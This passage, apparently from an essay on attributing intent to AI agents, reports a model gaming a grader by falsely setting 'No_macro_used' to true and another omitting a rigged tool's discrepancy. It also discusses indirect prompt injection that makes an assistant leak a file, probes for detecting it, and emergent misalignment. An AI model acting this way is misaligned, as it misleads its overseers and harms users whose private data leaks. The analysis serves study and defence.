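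A description of a model's activations is stronger evidence of intent when it fits what the model did. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead the grader, though the model wrote nothing about either. The variable is hard to explain as an honest mistake, so the descriptions and the behaviour support each other.

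In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to do a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. References to deception while it was still deciding what to report would have been much better evidence that it meant to deceive the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out 491 in advance, relied on that instead of the tool, and registered the mismatch as it answered. A separate analysis of its features also indicated that it had calculated the answer beforehand.

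## Whose intent it is when an agent has been hijacked

Even if researchers could show that an agent is set on doing something, someone other than its user might have caused that. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her inbox. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward a private file to an outside address, and the assistant follows it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the agent through material it reads for its task.

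The assistant forwarded the file, and probably did so intentionally. Leaking the file means giving it to someone the user does not want to have it, and the assistant may not have intended that, just as Anscombe's man can saw a plank intentionally without intentionally sawing Smith's plank. It depends on what happened when the assistant read the message. There are at least four possibilities:

- It took the message for its user's wish. It still aimed to do what she wanted but had a false belief about what that was.
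- It took on the stranger's task in place of its own.
- The message led it to play a different character, one who would leak a file.
- Someone had altered its activations or its weights, the numbers that training sets.

The same email goes out in all four cases. The table shows what each view of intention most naturally implies about whether the agent intended to leak the file.

| What happened | Internal-state view | Pattern view | Character view |
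|---|---|---|---|
| It mistook who was speaking | False | False | False |
| It took on a new task | True, if the new aim settles and guides what it does | True, if it keeps trying when something gets in its way | True of the assistant |
| Its character changed | True of the model, on the same condition | True from the change onwards | True of the new character, false of the assistant |
| Someone altered the model | Depends on what the alteration produced | Depends on how the agent acts afterwards | Undefined, if no character explains the act |

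People who think a model's output expresses no one's intentions would say in every case that only the stranger intended the leak.

### Mistaking who is speaking

One way to identify the first case is to tell the agent that the message came from a stranger. If it was only trying to do what its user wanted, it should no longer forward the file. This test uses the idea behind Ward and colleagues' definition, that we can infer an agent's reasons from what would change its behavior.

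A model receives all its input as one stream of text, with markers showing whether each passage comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models keep track of these sources. They placed the same passages of web text between each kind of marker and trained a probe on the model's activations to tell which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations. They then marked messages written by real users as tool output, which is how an email reaches an agent. In four models, the probe still gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of coming from the user. The models evidently represent text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text that comes from one.

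To test whether this affects what agents do, Ye and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B summarise web pages that contained a command to send out a private file. The command was the same in all 1,000 attempts, but the text around it varied. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group of attempts where the probe gave the command the lowest user scores, and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The score still predicted obedience after they controlled for what the surrounding text said about the source.

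This suggests that many hijackings of this model are cases of mistaken identity. But Ye and colleagues did not intervene on the state that the probe reads, and that state may not be a belief about who is speaking. Training teaches models to obey text between the user's markers, so the state could stand for "the user said this", which would be a belief and could be false, or for "do this", which is already close to an aim. The agent's report to the user could help show which it is. An agent that thinks it is obeying the user has no reason to hide what it did, and should mention that it forwarded the file as she asked.

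Other evidence makes it doubtful that models have a general representation of where text comes from. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that probes on four open models identified the marked source of a passage with a balanced accuracy of 97.5% to 100%. But further controls, including one that changed the words attributing the text to its source while keeping the source the same, suggested that the probes had learned to recognise particular labels rather than an abstract representation of the source.

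A model can also register a conflict between two sources and follow the one it should rank lower. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models standing instructions from a developer that contradicted the user's request. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of conflicts. But its activations contained a readable signal about how to resolve them, and steering the model with directions derived from that signal raised its compliance with the developer from 13% to 53%. An assistant could similarly have the information that a message came from a stranger and still follow its instructions.

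Resisting the message does not show that an agent knows who sent it, either. Ye and colleagues think current models resist mostly by recognising familiar attacks. A model that has learned to suspect any request to send out a private file may refuse the stranger, but may also refuse its user when she asks for the same thing.

### A new task or only new text?

An agent that knows the message came from a stranger and takes on the task anyway intends to give the stranger the file. It may be indifferent to the user's objections, so one could call the breach of her privacy a side effect, but the breach is unusually close to the means for a side effect.

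Researchers have built detectors that are supposed to notice when a model leaves its assigned task. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded a model's activations after it had read only the user's request, and again after it had also read a document. They gave a classifier the difference:

$$\Delta = h(\text{request and document}) - h(\text{request})$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token before the model replies. A linear classifier could detect from $\Delta$ whether the document contained a planted instruction, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all six models tested.

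They call what they detect "task drift", which suggests that the model has changed its task. But a second detector, which measured how far the activations had moved, gave similar readings whether or not the model then carried out the planted instruction. If the readings reflected a new intention, the models that ignored the instruction must have formed that intention and then dropped it, which seems unlikely.

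The detectors seem to respond to more than the presence of unfamiliar text. In one test, the same question appeared in some documents as a request to the model and in others as an ordinary part of the prose, and at the best layer the classifier separated the two with an AUROC of 0.997. In another, Mixtral 8x7B summarised old chat conversations, which are full of instructions meant for someone else. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt said only that the text was a conversation. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions inside, close to the 0.55 average for documents with nothing planted in them. The distance therefore seems to reflect whether the model treats something in the document as an instruction to itself. Recognising an instruction need not mean intending to follow it, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say that it is unclear what the activations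 capture.

Those were small models that read one document at a time. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied agents that take many steps, using eight models up to the size of Kimi K3. They labelled each step by whether the agent had just read a planted instruction, regardless of whether it obeyed. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions it had not been trained on.

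Several of their results are hard to explain if the probes detect an agent's new aim. A probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well on records of other models' runs as those models' own probes did, although Qwen was only reading about what another agent had seen. Probes also worked on two base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. The signal also weakened once the agent had written its tool call. An intention to forward the file should be at least as strong while the agent writes the command as it was before, but a reaction to something the agent just read could well fade.

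The probes may be responding to features that accompany the planted instruction rather than to the instruction itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tried to detect the attacks from seven simple numbers, such as how many messages had gone by and how long the latest tool output was. In applications familiar from training, a classifier using only these numbers reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. A planted instruction makes a tool output longer and tends to turn up at predictable points in the test runs, so a classifier can learn to recognise those points. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a probe on an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, since the probe may have detected only that something had appeared on top of the page.

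Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same point in an attack-free run of the same task. At the default threshold, the ordinary probe flagged a median of 80% of these harmless points. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices presented in the same format as an attack. Adding such cases to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%, and the new probe still ranked an attack above its harmless counterpart 98% of the time.

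The improved probe is much better evidence that a model distinguishes a stranger's request from ordinary text, but its labels still record what the agent read, not what it decided to do. In unfamiliar applications, the attacks the probe missed were mostly ones the agent had ignored, which hints at a closer connection to the agent's decision. The probe could be detecting the start of compliance, or some messages might simply be more conspicuous and therefore easier both to detect and to follow.

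Researchers looking for a new aim in a hijacked agent need to compare agents that obeyed a planted instruction with agents that read one and resisted. *DriftNet* (2026) treats failed attacks as a separate category, but it uses only the record of the agent's actions. It also describes a probe called BASIS that separates inputs a model would resist from inputs that would succeed. Such a probe comes closer to predicting what the agent will do. But if an agent rerun from the point where the probe took its reading sometimes obeys and sometimes refuses, it had not yet decided at that point, and any decision comes later, in what it writes.

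Dong and colleagues also tested something similar to telling the agent about the stranger. When their probe raised an alarm, they put a short warning about planted instructions at the start of the agent's written reasoning. In the hardest tests, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. If the planted instruction had replaced these agents' aims, they gave up the new ones very easily. But besides correcting a false belief, the warning may have acted as another instruction that replaced the stranger's aim with the original one.

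A better version of the test would state who sent the message without suggesting what to do about it. An agent that still forwards the file has not mistaken the stranger for its user, but it may have either adopted the stranger's aim or obeyed the message as it would any instruction it reads. To check, researchers could add a later email from a second stranger telling the agent to stop. An agent that obeys any instruction would stop, while one committed to the first stranger's task would ignore the second email or find a way around it.

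### When the character changes

A message could also change how the agent behaves in general. Most of the evidence that a narrow cause can have such a broad effect comes from training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The model began to behave badly in areas unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), other teams produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found that models trained on these different subjects had shifted internally in nearly the same direction.

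A common explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. Researchers test this with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They find a vector by prompting the model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and taking the difference in activations. Adding a persona vector for a bad trait makes a model misbehave, and subtracting it from a misaligned model makes the model behave better. How far training moves a model along the vector also predicts how its behaviour will change.

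Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these characters. In four open models, the harmful training had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening just one feature made an ordinary model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the model had learned the character from pretraining text, well before the harmful training.

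Not everyone accepts that one character replaces another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. After such training, models' answers to rating questions moved towards the ends of the scale, which looks more like a loss of detail than a switch to a well-defined villainous character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that one study proposing character as the mechanism reported only correlations, and that two other accounts of emergent misalignment don't involve characters.

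These disagreements affect what one can say about the inbox case. If a villain has taken over from the assistant, the villain, not the assistant, intended the leak. "The agent intended to leak the file" is then neither true nor false until someone specifies whether "the agent" means the assistant or the whole system of model and software. If the model is no longer playing any coherent character, the intention may belong to no one in particular. Someone who thinks that intentions are internal states can avoid the problem, because a state that settles and guides the action is in the model whichever character is speaking.

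It is less clear that reading an email could cause such a change. Ye and colleagues speculate that the enthusiastic tone of a product page might make an agent more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend the product, but they did not test this. An email is more likely to cause the change in combination with earlier training. *Knowingly Wrong* describes models that pass general tests and are misaligned only when certain words or circumstances recall their harmful training, and an email could contain those words.

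Researchers could test whether the message changed the agent's character or only its task by interrupting the agent just after it reads the message and asking about something unrelated, such as whether to return a lost wallet. The answer should stay the same if only the task has changed, but an agent with a new character would probably answer differently. Subtracting the relevant persona vector should also stop an agent whose character has changed from forwarding the file, but should have much less effect on one that thinks its user asked it to.

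### Altering the model directly

Philosophers have for decades discussed cases in which someone tampers with a person's mind. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes the best-known ones. In Derk Pereboom's, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason very selfishly, so he decides to kill a man called White. In one of Alfred Mele's, Sally is among the kindest people on Earth when she goes to bed. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of a murderer. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she makes a plan and carries it out.

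The stories belong to an argument about determinism, the idea that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Plum and Sally do not seem responsible for what they do. If ordinary people in a deterministic world are no different from them in any relevant way, then those people are not responsible either. Pereboom builds the argument through four cases. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum. In the second, he is programmed at the start of his life. In the third, his society brings him up to be selfish, and in the fourth, his selfishness has ordinary causes.

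Everyone can accept that Plum decides to kill White and that Sally plans a murder. Otherwise the stories would be pointless, because there would be no decision for anyone to be responsible for. So the fact that an outsider produced an intention does not show that the agent lacks it.

Steering a model's activations resembles what happens to Plum, and retraining its weights resembles what happens to Sally. Either could give an agent an aim, a false belief about who is speaking, or a different character, so this fourth case can turn into any of the other three. An alteration might also produce the tool call directly, as an electrode on a muscle can raise someone's arm without giving them an intention to raise it. Esakkiraja and colleagues altered a model's activations, and it responded to a request for a song by changing the volume. It is hard to say what the model could have been trying to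 do. To tell an implanted aim from a forced tool call in the inbox case, researchers could make the outside address reject the email. An agent with an implanted aim should look for another way to deliver the file, while an agent whose tool call was forced would have no reason to.

### Having an intention, owning it and being responsible

If Sally really does intend to kill her neighbour, then on Harry Frankfurt's view the intention is her own, odd as that seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* quotes him as saying that a manipulator may give a person "a new character", and that the person is then responsible for what this character leads them to do. He judges this by how a person's motives fit together when they act, and Sally endorses hers. On this account, an agent with a villain's character owns its intention to leak the file if the intention fits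 the rest of what it now values.

Mele thinks it also matters how someone came to have a value. The value is not their own if they cannot shed it and they acquired it in a way that bypassed their ability to evaluate it. The psychologists gave Sally no chance to consider her new values before she had them. By this standard, an aim that someone writes into an agent's weights is not the agent's own, but an aim the agent adopts after reading and considering a message could be.

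Agents don't give every message that kind of consideration. Ye and colleagues found that models can mistake outside text for their own reasoning if it is written in a similar style. When the models made this mistake, absurd arguments persuaded them 60% of the time, about as often as plausible ones (63%). An agent that accepts a stranger's argument as a conclusion it has already reached has not really evaluated it. This resembles the mistake Lindsey induced when a model claimed the word "bread" as its own, and it would count against the intent being the agent's own even though nobody changed the weights.

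Mele's condition is hard to apply to the way language models begin. In another of his stories, the goddess Diana creates a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will perform a particular act thirty years later. As De Marco and Cyr point out, she finishes her work before Ernie has any abilities to bypass, so she doesn't violate a rule against bypassing. The first stage of a model's training is a little like this. But developers often retrain a model after it has acquired a settled character, usually without waiting for it to evaluate the changes. If bypassing makes an aim foreign, an aim introduced by a developer's later correction would be as foreign as one introduced by a saboteur. One might accept that and say that the sabotage is wrong because the saboteur had no right to make the change.

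Bratman offers a third account of ownership, in which a plan is a person's own when it fits the policies and commitments that tie their life together over time. The assistant began by working for its user, so a sudden plan to serve a stranger would not be its own in this sense, even if it was fully committed to the plan. But most agents have a short history. If the hijacking happens in the first minute, the plan has little to conflict with except the user's request and the agent's habits from training.

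An agent that mistakes the stranger for its user intends to do what she wants, and that intention is its own on any of these accounts, but the leak is still hardly its fault. Criminal law deals with people in this position under the doctrine of innocent agency. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* describes an English case from 1840, in which a mother gave a nurse a vial of poison for her baby and told her it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but her five-year-old son found it and gave it to the baby, who died. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's own, and she was guilty of murder.

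The mother had not chosen the boy, just as someone who plants an instruction may not know which agent will read it. In another of the Department's examples, which is even closer to the inbox case, a thief tricks someone into fetching another person's goods from a storeroom, and the law attributes the fetching to the thief. In both cases, the person who acts has an ordinary intention, to give a baby what is in a bottle or to collect some goods, but lacks the knowledge that would make them guilty.

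The Australian provision covers only someone who procures the conduct of "another person", so it does not obviously apply to a stranger who hijacks a piece of software. A court might not need it, since it could treat the agent as a tool that the stranger used. Where the doctrine does apply, the prosecution has to show that the defendant brought about the conduct and had the guilty state of mind that the offence requires, but not that the agent was innocent. A court could take the same approach to the leaked file and convict the stranger without deciding what the assistant intended. A developer who wants to prevent the next leak does need to settle that question, because teaching an agent to recognise who is speaking will not help if it already knew who was speaking when it leaked the file.
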